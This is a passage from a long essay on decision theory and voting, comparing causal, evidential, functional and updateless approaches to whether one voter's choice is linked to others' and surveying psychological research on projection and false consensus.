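Causal decision theorists already have a method for making this separation. They represent the world as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, they cut the arrows leading into it, set the act to "vote" or "abstain", and recalculate its effects. Cutting the arrows stops the assumption from changing their beliefs about the act's causes. The method also works for an option that the agent is certain to reject, because it doesn't depend on the act's earlier probability.

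Timeless decision theory applies the same operation to a different part of the diagram. It adds a node for the output of the agent's algorithm, with arrows to every place where the algorithm runs. Setting that node to "vote" changes the votes of all the copies together. Functional decision theory generalises this. Arbital writes its rule as

Q(s) = (argmax over π of Σ U(o) × P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▹ o))(s)

Here Q is the whole calculation the agent is carrying out, and s is the information it has. A policy, π, assigns an action to each piece of information the agent might receive. The expression ⌜Q = π⌝ is the statement that the calculation returns π, and o runs over the possible outcomes. "Argmax" picks the policy with the highest total, and the final (s) applies that policy to the information at hand. The triangle stands for "if this logical fact held, this outcome would follow". Arbital explains that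 nobody has yet produced an exact procedure for calculating it.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) blame the failures of evidential decision theory on its use of ordinary conditionals as counterfactuals, and those of causal decision theory on "impossible interventions", such as changing one copy's vote while holding the other's fixed. MIRI, the research institute where both worked, describes their theory in its announcement *New paper* as causal decision theory with a wider notion of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this notion subjunctive dependence, and it includes causal dependence as a special case. Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented the theory to academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

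None of these theories has an accepted rule for deciding which other facts change along with the node. For example, the majority-vote programs A and B from earlier share two of their three bits, but the theories don't settle what happens to B if we set A's output to 1.

- The shared bits are inputs to A, so we might cut the arrows from them and leave them alone. B still has a probability of 1/2 of returning 1, and the link strength is 0.
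- We might let the assumption about A's output change our beliefs about the bits. B's probability is then 3/4 if A returns 1 and 1/4 if it returns 0, as with conditioning, and the link strength is 1/2.
- We might decide that the agent is really choosing the part of the calculation that both programs share, and set both shared bits to 1 or both to 0. B then always agrees with A, and the link strength is 1.

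The claim that a voter has partial control over people who partly resemble her depends on which of these diagrams one chooses. For the opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time, Soares and Fallenstein sketch a diagram with one arrow from the agent's algorithm and one from a source of randomness. This links the opponent to the agent correctly, but only because the opponent's rule refers to the agent's algorithm, whereas a neighbour who has never heard of the voter follows no such rule.

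Soares and Fallenstein also ask what it means to suppose that a deterministic algorithm returns something it doesn't return. Some law of logic would have to fail, and they don't know which one or what its failure would imply for other algorithms. They aren't sure the question has a meaningful answer.

Arbital replies that many philosophers treat causal counterfactuals as self-evident, and that functional decision theory is no less precise than causal decision theory presented that way. The comparison is fair for textbook problems, but a causal theorist who is unsure of her causal diagram can test it by experiment. A logical theorist can't do the same by randomising her choices, because randomising breaks the dependence she wants to measure.

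### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in a 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The theory combines choosing a whole policy with deciding an algorithm's output wherever the algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein note that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn each arrived at the second idea independently.

Dai models the world as a set of programs. For each output its algorithm might return, the agent uses a "mathematical intuition" module to assign probabilities to how those programs would run, and it then returns the output that scores best. Dai didn't specify how the module works, so the theory as stated leaves open whether to use conditioning or intervention. A module could search for proofs as Slepnev's agent does, condition on the output using a logical inductor's prices, or alter a node in a diagram.

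One kind of module can therefore fail without invalidating the rest of the theory. But a voter who wants to know how many people will vote if she does would have to get that number from the module, so updateless decision theory alone does not answer her question. Soares and Fallenstein warn that a module that conditions on the algorithm's output would bring back the problem of options with probability zero.

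### Two neighbours with the same upbringing

The choice between conditioning and intervention matters most when people resemble each other because of something in their past. Suppose our voter and her neighbour had the same upbringing, which was one of two kinds that are equally likely as far as she knows. Each of them votes with probability 0.8 given the first kind and 0.4 given the second. Given the upbringing, their decisions are independent.

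Before she learns anything about her own decision, each of them has a 0.6 chance of voting. The chance that both vote is the average of 0.8² and 0.4², which is 0.4. If she conditions on voting, the neighbour's chance of voting is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The chance that he votes and she doesn't is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.2. Her chance of abstaining is 0.4, so if she conditions on abstaining, his chance of voting is 0.2/0.4, or 0.50. Conditioning on voting raises the probability of the high-turnout upbringing from 1/2 to 2/3, and conditioning on abstaining lowers it to 1/4.

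If she intervenes, she cuts the arrow from the upbringing to her decision. Whatever she does, both kinds of upbringing stay equally likely and the neighbour's chance is 0.60.

Now suppose there is also a one in four chance that the neighbour decides by exactly the same computation as she does, and so is sure to make the same choice. Otherwise he decides as before. Conditioning gives his chance of voting as 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75 if she votes and 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 if she abstains. Intervening on the shared computation gives 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.6 = 0.70 if she votes and 3/4 × 0.6 = 0.45 if she abstains.

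| What the neighbours share | Method | His chance if she votes | His chance if she abstains | Link strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing only | Conditioning | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Upbringing only | Intervention | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Upbringing, and one time in four a computation | Conditioning | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Upbringing, and one time in four a computation | Intervention | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

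Suppose a voter has a hundred such neighbours, all from her community, with no shared computation. An evidential theorist in her position expects about 17 more of them to vote if she votes than if she doesn't, while a logical theorist who intervenes expects the same number to vote either way.

The evidential theorist can argue that 0.67 is the correct probability. Anyone who saw our voter leave for the polls would use it, and so would she a minute later. If she decides with a different number, a bookmaker can try to exploit the mismatch. Suppose she is going to vote anyway, and he offers her, as part of the same choice, a ticket that pays $1 if her neighbour stays at home. If she calculates by intervention, the ticket is worth 40 cents to her, so she buys it for 39. Once she has voted, she counts her vote as evidence and values the ticket at only 33 cents, so she sells it back for 34. She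 has lost 5 cents whatever the neighbour does. A careful voter would foresee the second trade and refuse the first, but she would still have to explain why she should decide whether to vote using a probability that she will abandon as soon as she has voted.

She explains that the upbringing is over and no choice of hers can affect it. She may be glad to learn that she is the kind of person who votes, because it is a good sign about her neighbours, but producing good signs isn't the same as producing good results. The philosopher David Lewis called acting to produce good signs "an irrational policy of managing the news".

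Soares and Fallenstein describe how someone could exploit an agent who chooses actions for the news they would bring. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly. She asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. If the investor follows evidential decision theory, it reasons from the request that paying means losing $100 million and refusing means losing $150 million, so it pays.

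An investor of this kind receives the request whenever there is no scandal. It expects to lose about $100.2 million in all, while one that always refuses expects to lose $0.6 million. An evidential theorist can avoid the larger loss by choosing a policy before any request arrives, since the policy of refusing is also better news. Choosing in advance doesn't help in the case of the neighbours, because voting is still good news about their upbringing unless the voter knows her own motives well enough that her choice adds no evidence.

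Functional decision theory assumes this kind of self-knowledge, because its agent knows its own algorithm. Arbital concedes that this doesn't always describe people well.

A causal theorist gives the same answer as intervention in the upbringing case but not in the shared-computation case, where her estimate is still 0.60 whichever choice she assumes. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to turn out worse than another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces such recommendations to the idea that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it works out for the people who have it. He thinks it is rational to take both of Newcomb's boxes when both are transparent, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

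*Operationalizing FDT* answers the causal theorist with a small election. Someone runs three simulations of a deterministic person, each of which can press a button. If at least two press it, the person gets $1,000. If exactly one does, the person loses $1. The simulations can't disagree, so the penalty can never apply. Yet a causal reasoner who expects the others not to press will refrain to avoid the penalty. *Operationalizing FDT* admits that functional decision theory also considers impossible cases, but finds it much less reasonable to consider one in which the simulations disagree.

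As with the two towns that had the same turnout records, a logical theorist also needs to know where the resemblance comes from. If parents in high-turnout communities only bought houses near the polling station, the natural figure for the link is 0. If they taught their children an argument for voting, and the children each work through it again on polling day, the link is above 0, but she can't say by how much without a rule for drawing the diagram.

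### Later proposals

Several later writers have tried to combine the two methods or to replace intuition with a procedure. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds fixed all the facts that a decision doesn't causally affect, but evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If those facts determine what our voter does, then assuming that she votes means assuming a past that leads her to vote, and she should use the evidential figures of 0.67 and 0.50. If they leave her choice open, she learns nothing about the past from the assumption and should use 0.60 for both. Someone unsure whether the past determines her choice would give some weight to each assessment. She can't set those weights using turnout records or an analysis of her reasoning, because they depend on a question about determinism that neither can settle.

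*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rationality so that an agent needs accurate expectations only about the options it takes, not about what the others would have brought. The agent faces a long series of decisions and has many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations bring the promised reward. A voter gets few chances to test anything, since elections are rare and no two are alike. And if her neighbours' decisions don't vary with her tests, the tests will show no link between her choice and theirs, just as random exploration shows none.

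The missing rule for logical interventions is still a subject of speculation. In *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, the blogger jackmastermind hopes that functional decision theory covers a narrow enough range of cases for a formal solution to work, despite the limits Gödel and Turing found on what formal systems and programs can settle.

*Operationalizing FDT* gives a more concrete procedure. We first guess a diagram of how the logical facts depend on one another, then check it against our probabilities. For example, if the diagram connects programs A and B only through their shared bits, then once we know those bits, learning A's output shouldn't change our probabilities for B. If it does, we revise the diagram. To intervene, we forget everything we have observed downstream of the agent's output, cut the arrows leading into that output, and condition on the output we want to consider.

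The check requires some uncertainty, because facts we already know for certain show no dependence. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests going back to an earlier state of the reasoner, such as a logical inductor's prices on an earlier day. Another suggestion is to count two facts as connected if their shortest proofs, or the shortest persuasive arguments for them, share structure. A reader doubted that this could represent negative dependence, because a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove. But a proof that our voter votes might shorten a proof that some opponent stays home, so the measure could at least detect a connection.

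Even with perfect probabilities, several diagrams can pass the check. One diagram for A and B has arrows from the shared bits to both outputs. Another has an arrow from A's output to the bits and one from the bits to B's output. Both imply that A and B are independent once we know the bits, so probabilities over these facts alone can't decide between them. But setting A's output changes nothing about B in the first diagram, and gives 3/4 against 1/4 in the second. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests that diagrams with many more facts would usually reveal which way the arrows run. It acknowledges that a proper formal theory would have to work without the initial guess.

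## Which voters are linked to the choice, and how strongly

Whether the voter conditions on her choice or intervenes on it, she needs to know what she has in common with other people. A good starting point is the reason that would change her decision if she gave it more or less weight. General resemblance doesn't tell her whom to count, because nearly everyone shares some of her reasons but nobody reasons exactly as she does.

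In the LessWrong exchange of 2010, one commenter used bad weather as an example. Suppose a Kang supporter would certainly vote on a dry day, but it is raining. If she decides to vote despite the rain, she shares that decision with everyone else who is hesitating because of the rain, whichever candidate they support. If she is hesitating because Kang has run a dull campaign, she shares her decision with other lukewarm Kang supporters. The commenter claimed that by voting in spite of the weather, a person "establishes" that people in similar situations vote, and a reader asked what that word could mean. On the evidential and logical views, it means only that, on the assumption that she votes, she should expect more people in similar situations to vote.

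Many people who notice the rain are not in this group, because they would vote or stay at home whatever the weather. Her decision about whether to vote in the rain has no bearing on what they do.

Reasons are rarely this separate. Another commenter thought people ask themselves something more like "does this candidate inspire me enough to go out in the rain?" If so, the weather may keep more of one side's voters at home than the other's. A Californian in the same discussion felt guilty that a ballot measure to legalise marijuana had failed. He hadn't voted because he had put off registering until it was too late, and he suspected that the same disorganisation had kept others on his side from voting.

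### Several decisions, several groups

In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Yudkowsky suggests that a voter may share her decision to vote with one group of people and her choice of candidate with another. Suppose 10,000 people are hesitating because of the rain, each with a link of 0.1 to our voter. If she votes, she should expect 1,000 more of them to vote than if she doesn't. If those 1,000 divide 520 to 480 in Kang's favour, his margin grows by 40. Now suppose she is also undecided between the candidates, and 300 people are comparing the two health plans in much the same way as she is. Their chance of choosing Kang is 50 percentage points higher if she chooses him than if she chooses Kodos. If she chooses Kang, she should therefore expect 150 more of them to choose him too. Each of those 150 would otherwise have voted for Kodos, so the margin moves by 300, far more than the 40 votes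 from the larger group.

People who reason alike may also find voting more or less difficult. Yudkowsky suggests that they could then share a step in their reasoning, such as giving weight to the good of other citizens. Several people might take this step and still act differently, because one lives next to the polling station and another would have to pay a babysitter. Alternatively, they might share a threshold for how much trouble voting is worth, with some individual variation. Yudkowsky finds it hard to see how anyone could extract such a threshold from the decisions of so many people.

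In a simple example, the trip to the polls takes each of 6,000 people between 0 and 60 minutes, with the times evenly spread. They all think alike, and as far as our voter can tell, they will conclude that voting is worth a trip of up to either 20 or 30 minutes. Her own trip takes 25. If she votes, the threshold is 30 minutes and 3,000 people vote; if she abstains, the threshold is 20 minutes and 2,000 vote. Her link is 1 to the 1,000 people whose trips take between 20 and 30 minutes and 0 to all the others, even though everyone uses the same rule. Individual variation would weaken the strongest links and spread them over more people. Either way, her strongest links are to people who find the decision about as close as she does.

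The shared decision could also be to vote with a certain probability. One commenter guessed that if everybody knew that all eligible voters followed updateless decision theory, each would vote with some small probability, perhaps below 10%. In an electorate of a million that favours Kang by 52 to 48, a probability of 5% would bring out about 50,000 people and give Kang an expected lead of 2,000. Chance would typically shift that lead by only about 220 votes, so the result would almost certainly be the same as with full turnout, with a twentieth of the effort. These voters would share the choice of 5%, but one voter's random draw would be no evidence about the others' draws. The commenter admitted that he couldn't derive this answer and had little idea how to apply it to humans.

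Hardly anyone decides whether to vote by applying logical decision theory, and Yudkowsky considers two conclusions that a reader of the theory might draw. One is that her group is so small that she shouldn't bother to vote until more people know the theory. The other is that she can count herself among everyone who votes on ordinary grounds, because the theory largely agrees with what people thought before they heard of any theory and only removes an obstacle to voting that causal decision theory had created.

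How many voters are linked to a person's choice depends on what she still has to decide. Suppose a woman always thought that people like her should vote, and then read that a single vote almost never matters. If she is deciding whether to accept this objection, she shares the question only with others who have heard it, and the millions who haven't will act the same way whatever she decides. If she has already rejected the objection and is deciding whether voting is worth the trouble today, she shares the question with a large part of the electorate.

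The group of people whose choices are linked can also be very small. Many people support higher taxes, including on themselves, but almost nobody pays extra tax voluntarily. Someone considering a voluntary payment therefore can't assume that many others are considering one too. Yudkowsky doesn't think everyone should vote. Voting may still be irrational if the linked group is too small, if no election is likely to be close or if the candidates are very similar.

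### How much two voters have to share

Some logical decision theorists argue that the choices of two people with different minds can be linked, because the two need to share only the part of their reasoning that settles the choice at hand. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Two very different players may recognise the game, do the same short calculation and both go for the stag. If they were each asked to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for matching, their pictures probably wouldn't match, because each drawing depends on many personal details that the other player lacks.

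On this view, a voter has more in common with strangers when she decides by a simple consideration than when she draws on her family history and everything she has read. A person torn between rival theories of rational choice may be using a procedure that is nearly unique to her. Someone whose mind is already made up also learns little about others from her own choice. So on the evidential view, the voters with the strongest links to others should be those who are still undecided and are deciding by a simple consideration.

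A related proposal treats the shared part as a small decision-maker. In the usual account of acausal coordination, each of two agents has to model the other, which requires a lot of knowledge. Instead, both could consult a simpler idea, such as "vote unless you're ill", which each can understand without knowing anything about the other. If both let the idea influence them, its verdict affects what both do.

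Suppose two people each follow the shared idea 60% of the time and otherwise choose at random, and the idea is equally likely to favour voting or staying at home. The correlation between their choices is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If one of them knows that she is following the idea this time, the correlation between her choice and the other person's is 0.6.

The proposal explains how dissimilar people can be linked, but not how broadly to describe what they share. Our voter could describe her choice as ignoring this afternoon's drizzle, ignoring bad weather, or not letting small inconveniences keep her from things that matter. The broader descriptions cover more people, but the links to them are weaker because people who accept a general principle apply it differently. The estimate depends on the number of people multiplied by the average strength of the link, and there is no agreed rule for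 choosing a description.

### Opponents who decide alike

If the reason that tips a voter's decision whether to vote has nothing to do with politics, the voters linked to her may include as many opponents as allies, in which case their votes cancel out. A participant in the 2010 exchange asked why he should bother to vote if his decision was linked to those of a thousand Democrats and a thousand Republicans.

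One participant replied that an exact balance is a very narrow hypothesis with nothing to support it. A third participant answered that without information favouring one side, any surplus of linked Republicans is as likely as an equal surplus of linked Democrats, so the expected effect is still zero. The first claim is about the actual effect and the second is about its expected value, which can be zero even though the effect is almost certainly large in one direction or the other.

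This distinction alone gives nobody a reason to vote. If our voter's decision would shift the margin by 100 votes, and she thinks the shift is as likely to help Kodos as Kang, the possible gain and loss cancel, assuming each of those votes has about the same chance of being decisive. That leaves only the value of her own ballot. But if the effect is unknown, rather than known to be zero, she can look for evidence about its direction.

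Her own allegiance is some evidence of which party is favoured by the people who decide as she does. One commenter pointed out that a Democrat is more representative of Democrats than of Republicans, so more of those people should be Democrats. Another replied that the parties' supporters probably differ too little in how they deal with rain for this to matter much. Her reason for the choice is usually better evidence. For example, people who stay at home for lack of enthusiasm leave the election to keener voters, which favours a candidate with a small, devoted following over one with broad but mild support.

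The next table compares three reasons, using invented figures and assuming a link of 0.1 to everyone in each group. The last column leaves out our voter's own ballot, which adds one vote to Kang's margin.

| Reason that would tip her decision | Linked Kang supporters | Linked Kodos supporters | Expected change in Kang's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5,200 | 4,800 | +40 |
| Kang's dull campaign | 2,000 | 0 | +200 |
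| Kang's controversial tax plan | 2,000 | 2,500 | −50 |

The tax plan is the kind of example Fullhart uses. He grants that plans for more redistribution might bring a candidate's supporters to the polls and also alarm her opponents into voting, but he thinks these effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. In *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* he adds that supporters of each party increasingly live near one another and share habits and beliefs. This should strengthen the links within each party, but it should also make the choices of one party's supporters stronger evidence that the other party's supporters will choose the opposite. He can't say which effect is larger. He also notes that some collective problems don't involve two large, hostile coalitions, though elections usually do.

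His reply shows that the effect is probably not zero, but a voter also needs to know which candidate it favours. In the third row of the table, the cancellation is also inexact, and the imbalance favours Kodos. An evidential theorist in that position should stay at home even though she wants Kang to win. Fullhart accepts this consequence for some members of permanent political minorities, whose abstention could be evidence that an even larger number of their opponents will abstain.

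He also accepts that, on the evidential view, undecided voters who choose more or less at random and find that they have always voted for the loser should vote for the candidate they think is worse. A logical theorist can ignore this record unless some shared reasoning explains it.

Such cases can't be typical. Fullhart gives the example of ten people, one of whom always chooses differently from the other nine. Each of the nine agrees with eight people and disagrees with only one. A similar limit applies to turnout. If n people all have the same chance of voting, the variance of their total is proportional to 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between pairs of them. A variance can't be negative, so r can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). For a typical voter, therefore, negative correlations with everyone else can remove at most one expected vote, which would cancel her own, while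 positive correlations can add thousands.

### Starting from the usual turnout

Another objection in the 2010 discussion was that we know from past elections roughly how many people vote, so a voter should consider the effect of adding one vote to the usual total, not a distant total that will almost certainly not occur. The commenter compared voting to donating to research on laboratory-grown meat. If everybody donated, the researchers would have more money than they could use, but that is irrelevant to one person deciding whether to give. The commenter made an exception for people influenced by something that may be influencing many others at the same time, such as a national bestseller.

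This is a good answer to the question "what if everybody stayed at home?" Our voter should not expect empty polling stations on the assumption that she abstains. But the record gives a range of totals, and her choice may be evidence about where in that range this year's total will fall. The coin-toss model, with 100 million people and a forecast error of 2 points, gave a difference of 160,000 votes, which is well within the ordinary variation between elections.

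Besides bestsellers, the exception covers other influences that may move many people at once, such as rain across half the country, a scandal in the last week of the campaign, or a widely repeated argument about wasted votes. So even after the objection, the voter still has to find out who else is responding to whatever is moving her.

### Do people treat their own choices as evidence?

Psychologists have tested whether people believe in such links. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, the students imagined that they supported Party A in a country with four million supporters of each party and four million independents. One group read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates,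 so the independents would decide the result. The other read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win.

Students in the second group were more likely to say that they would vote and to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A. According to Quattrone and Tversky, a single vote had the same causal impact under both theories. They called the students' belief the voter's illusion.

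The first theory is the case of exact cancellation, since every increase in Party A's turnout comes with an equal increase on the other side. The students were therefore responding to the feature that matters on the evidential view. Those who thought they could cause others to vote were mistaken, but someone can, without making that mistake, expect like-minded people to vote if she does. The experiment can't measure how strong real links are, because the researchers invented both theories. The student critic on Wikisum also doubts that people would behave in a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire.

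In the other experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some learned that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others learned the opposite. On the second trial, their tolerance changed in the direction they had heard was healthy. They were clearly managing the news, because keeping an arm in cold water doesn't improve the heart. Quattrone and Tversky explain both results the same way, but a logical theorist would separate them, because other voters' turnout may depend on reasoning that resembles a student's decision about voting, while nobody's life expectancy depends on reasoning that resembles her decision about the water.

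Newcomb's problem tests more directly whether people care about facts they can't affect. When *Scientific American* invited readers' opinions in 1974, 483 of the 652 who replied, or 74%, said they would take only the closed box. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (2024), Greene, Latham and colleagues report two newer experiments in which a game-show host offers the participant $1,000. A machine has already put $1,000,000 into her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse the offer. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, as an evidential theorist would. In the second, 61 of 92 took it.

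The second experiment differed in three ways. The researchers added a sentence saying that the machine used information it had collected before the show, asked what would happen if the prediction was wrong as well as if it was right, and recruited people through a different website. They suspect that the change in questions mattered most, because it drew attention to the money either being there or not. In each experiment, they excluded about 70% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

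A small change in presentation reversed the majority, so a voter can't look up what fraction of the electorate reasons acausally. But people can be linked without having a view about Newcomb's problem, as long as they decide for the same reasons.

Copies of a language model resemble one another much more closely than voters do, because they run the same computation. Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, tested models from several companies. Models that did better on questions with agreed answers tended to give more evidential answers to questions on which decision theorists disagree. Those models are now far out of date, and the answers show only which view a model expresses. Measuring the link between two copies would require observing how often they act alike. The link could fall below 1 if the copies receive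 different prompts or choose their words partly at random.

### Projection and accuracy

Fullhart's psychological evidence comes from research on the false consensus effect. In *The "false consensus effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) had participants read a short story that ended in a choice, estimate how many of their peers would choose each option and then say what they would do themselves. Participants who preferred an option tended to give higher estimates for it than participants who rejected it. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, describe a 1985 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and co-authors that combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect. The size of the effect varied with the number of choices participants had to make and the order of the questions. A large replication project found the effect again in 2018.

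The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that much of the false consensus effect could be sound reasoning, despite its name. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, illustrate his point with an urn of coloured chips. A woman who has drawn a blue chip should give a higher estimate of the proportion of blue chips than her fiancé, who hasn't drawn any. If every proportion was equally likely beforehand, drawing one blue chip raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and drawing a chip of another colour lowers it to 1/3. The justified gap between 2/3 and 1/3, about 33 percentage points, is the same as the link strength that the coin-toss model gave for complete ignorance about turnout.

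The gap between the two groups' estimates in a false-consensus study is therefore a rough measure of how strong people think their links to others are. It is rough because the groups may differ in other ways. For example, people tend to spend time with others like themselves, so those who prefer an option may have met more people who prefer it.

Krueger and Clement tested whether people project too much. They asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, and later what percentage of adults would agree with each. For every statement, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. The researchers then correlated each student's answers with the errors in their estimates. The correlation would have been zero if students had projected by the right amount, but it averaged 0.16, which means they tended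 to overestimate agreement more on the statements they agreed with. Neither warning the students about the bias nor showing them the true percentage after each estimate significantly reduced it.

In another of their experiments, the bias remained even after participants saw the unanimous answers of 20 randomly chosen people. By the urn calculation, those 20 answers should reduce the gap between the estimates of someone who agrees and someone who disagrees from 33 points to about 4. The participants gave a single answer too much weight because it was their own.

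*Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987) had found that projecting can still improve accuracy. Most people are in the majority more often than not. In an example from Krueger and Clement, 70% of film-goers like each of two actors and 30% like each of two others. If tastes for the four actors are independent, a film-goer's likes and dislikes will be positively correlated with the actors' popularity 65% of the time and negatively correlated only 8% of the time. A film-goer who ranks the actors' popularity by her own taste will therefore usually do better than one who guesses.

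This is evidence that real people are informative about one another, which the voting experiment couldn't provide. But the students already held the attitudes they reported, so the experiments didn't measure how much more a voter would learn from her final decision.

Committed voters are especially likely to misjudge which side a linked group favours. *If They Were to Vote, They Would Vote for Us* reports field studies in which voters expected their party's share of the vote to rise if nonvoters also took part. They overestimated their party's support even after seeing poll-based forecasts, by an amount that depended on how committed they were. Such an error can greatly change the estimate. If our voter believes that 60% of the 10,000 people hesitating in the rain support Kang, she will expect her decision to add 200 votes to his margin. If the true figure is 52%, she should expect it to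 add only 40.

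## Polls, past turnout and other information already received

By polling day a voter has usually learned a good deal about what other people will do, so on the evidential view she learns less from her own choice. Suppose a forecaster expects half of a town's 100,000 people to vote, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. In the coin-toss model, the voter's link to each of them is 0.0064, and she expects 640 more of them to vote if she votes than if she stays at home. A pollster then publishes an independent estimate, also of 50%, with a standard error of 2 points. Combining the two estimates reduces the standard error to about 1.8 points, the link to 0.0013 and the expected number of extra voters to 128.

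Decision theorists call this screening off. A known fact removes evidence that one event would otherwise give about another, and here the poll removes four fifths of it. Learning a single friend's vote removes far less. Once he announces it, the link to him is 0 because his vote is no longer in doubt, but he is only one of 100,000 people. If the unknown turnout rate follows a beta distribution, a common choice for an unknown proportion, a voter who starts with a link of 0.0016 to strangers has to see what 625 of them do before the link to the rest halves.

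### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky argues that screening off makes an evidential voter's estimate much lower than a logical voter's. The evidential voter has already watched people like herself vote in earlier elections, or read the statistics, so she learns little about their votes from her own. A logical voter still counts everyone whose vote depends on her algorithm, even if she already expects them to vote.

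He compares the voter's information to what the chooser sees in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The alien has put the million in its box only if he predicted that the chooser, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000 behind. An evidential theorist who sees the million takes both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 would no longer be evidence of anything good. The alien foresees this, so she hardly ever sees the million. A logical theorist would leave the $1,000, so she nearly always sees the million.

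In the contest where Kang has 50,220 certain votes and Kodos has 50,833, our voter and 700 other Kang supporters reason identically. Suppose a pollster who is never wrong tells each of the 701 what the other 700 will do. If an evidential theorist is told that the others will vote, she sees that Kang will win by 87 without her and stays at home. If she is told that they won't, she also stays at home, because Kang will lose whatever she does. Since all 701 reason this way, the only accurate report is that the others will abstain, and Kang loses by 613. Logical theorists would adopt a policy of voting whatever the report, so the accurate report would be that the others will vote, and Kang would win by 88.

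Real polls are much less informative than a transparent box. After the town's poll, an evidential voter still counts 128 people. The logical estimate is not necessarily larger than the evidential one, because a logical theorist leaves out any dependence that comes from passing moods or a mild infection.

Fullhart, in *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, answers the objection that one vote is insignificant evidence compared with polls and historical trends. In a typical American presidential election, several swing states remain uncertain, so even in a safe state a voter's choice gives her some evidence about those. Many voters also haven't seen most of the polls. More generally, he replies that the same data can reveal correlations. A voter might discover that she has backed the winner in every past election, or that other people are weighing the same considerations as she is.

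Turnout records show how this can happen. If turnout in the last four elections was 46, 54, 46 and 54%, our voter knows the average well, but the swings of about 4 points around it are also evidence that people's decisions are linked. Four results of exactly 50% would have suggested almost no link. Having always backed the winner, as in Fullhart's example, is weaker evidence of a link. If every winner got 52% and voters' choices were independent, about one voter in 14 would still have backed the last four winners.

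### Knowing one's own motives

Fullhart notes that the objection about polls resembles the tickle defence, an argument that evidential theorists can agree with causal theorists about Newcomb's problem. The "tickle" is a desire or urge that the agent can feel before she acts. If she already knows which motives she is acting on, her act gives her no further evidence about people who share them.

Suppose the two neighbours have the same upbringing, and that upbringing affects voting only by giving people a sense of civic duty. One kind of upbringing does this with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. People vote if and only if they have this sense of duty, apart from rare slips that are independent from person to person. If our voter notices that she has it, she should raise her estimate of her neighbour's chance of voting to about 0.67. If she notices that she lacks it, she should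 lower her estimate to about 0.50. Either way, she learns this before she acts, so conditioning on whether she votes no longer changes her estimate.

Evidential theorists who want to keep some link reply that a voter can know her motives without knowing what she will do. She may be fully aware that she wants Kang to win, dislikes the rain and feels guilty about abstaining, and still not know how she will weigh these against each other. In the discussion accompanying *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 LessWrong post on evidential decision theory (EDT), the post's author similarly describes decision-making as a process that requires uncertainty about one's own future behaviour. The author also says that the deliberation and its result can be evidence about what similar decision-makers are doing.

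If we accept both the defence and the reply, the evidential estimate moves towards the interventional one. In the version where the neighbour had a one in four chance of running the same computation as our voter, conditioning gave a link of 0.375 and intervention gave 0.25. Once she has noticed the motives that come from her upbringing, only the shared computation still connects her choice to his, so conditioning also gives 0.25. This depends on her being good at noticing her motives, and many people aren't good at it.

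The philosopher Ellery Eells made the stronger claim that ideal deliberation would eventually remove all evidence that doesn't rest on perceived causes. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* replies that such deliberation would still not always end in the right action. Evidential and causal theorists would agree in problems where the rational option is better whatever the circumstances, but not every problem of this type has such an option. The choice of whether to vote usually doesn't, because voting is better when one vote decides the election and worse when it doesn't.

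Deliberation could go wrong in this way in the vote of five programs, where a causal reasoner's choice depends on its estimate of the other two linked votes. Suppose it first leans towards no, takes this as evidence about the others, and lowers its estimate below the 10% it needs to vote yes. It then votes no because of what it inferred from its initial leaning, even if its final choice adds no further evidence.

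### Psy-Kosh's problem

So far the voter has used her information to adjust how much she infers from her own choice. A problem named after Psy-Kosh, a LessWrong user, raises the question of whether she should act on her updated probabilities at all.

Ten people want a charity to receive as much money as possible. The organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads, he picks one of them at random to be a decider, and on tails he picks nine. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others, and asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

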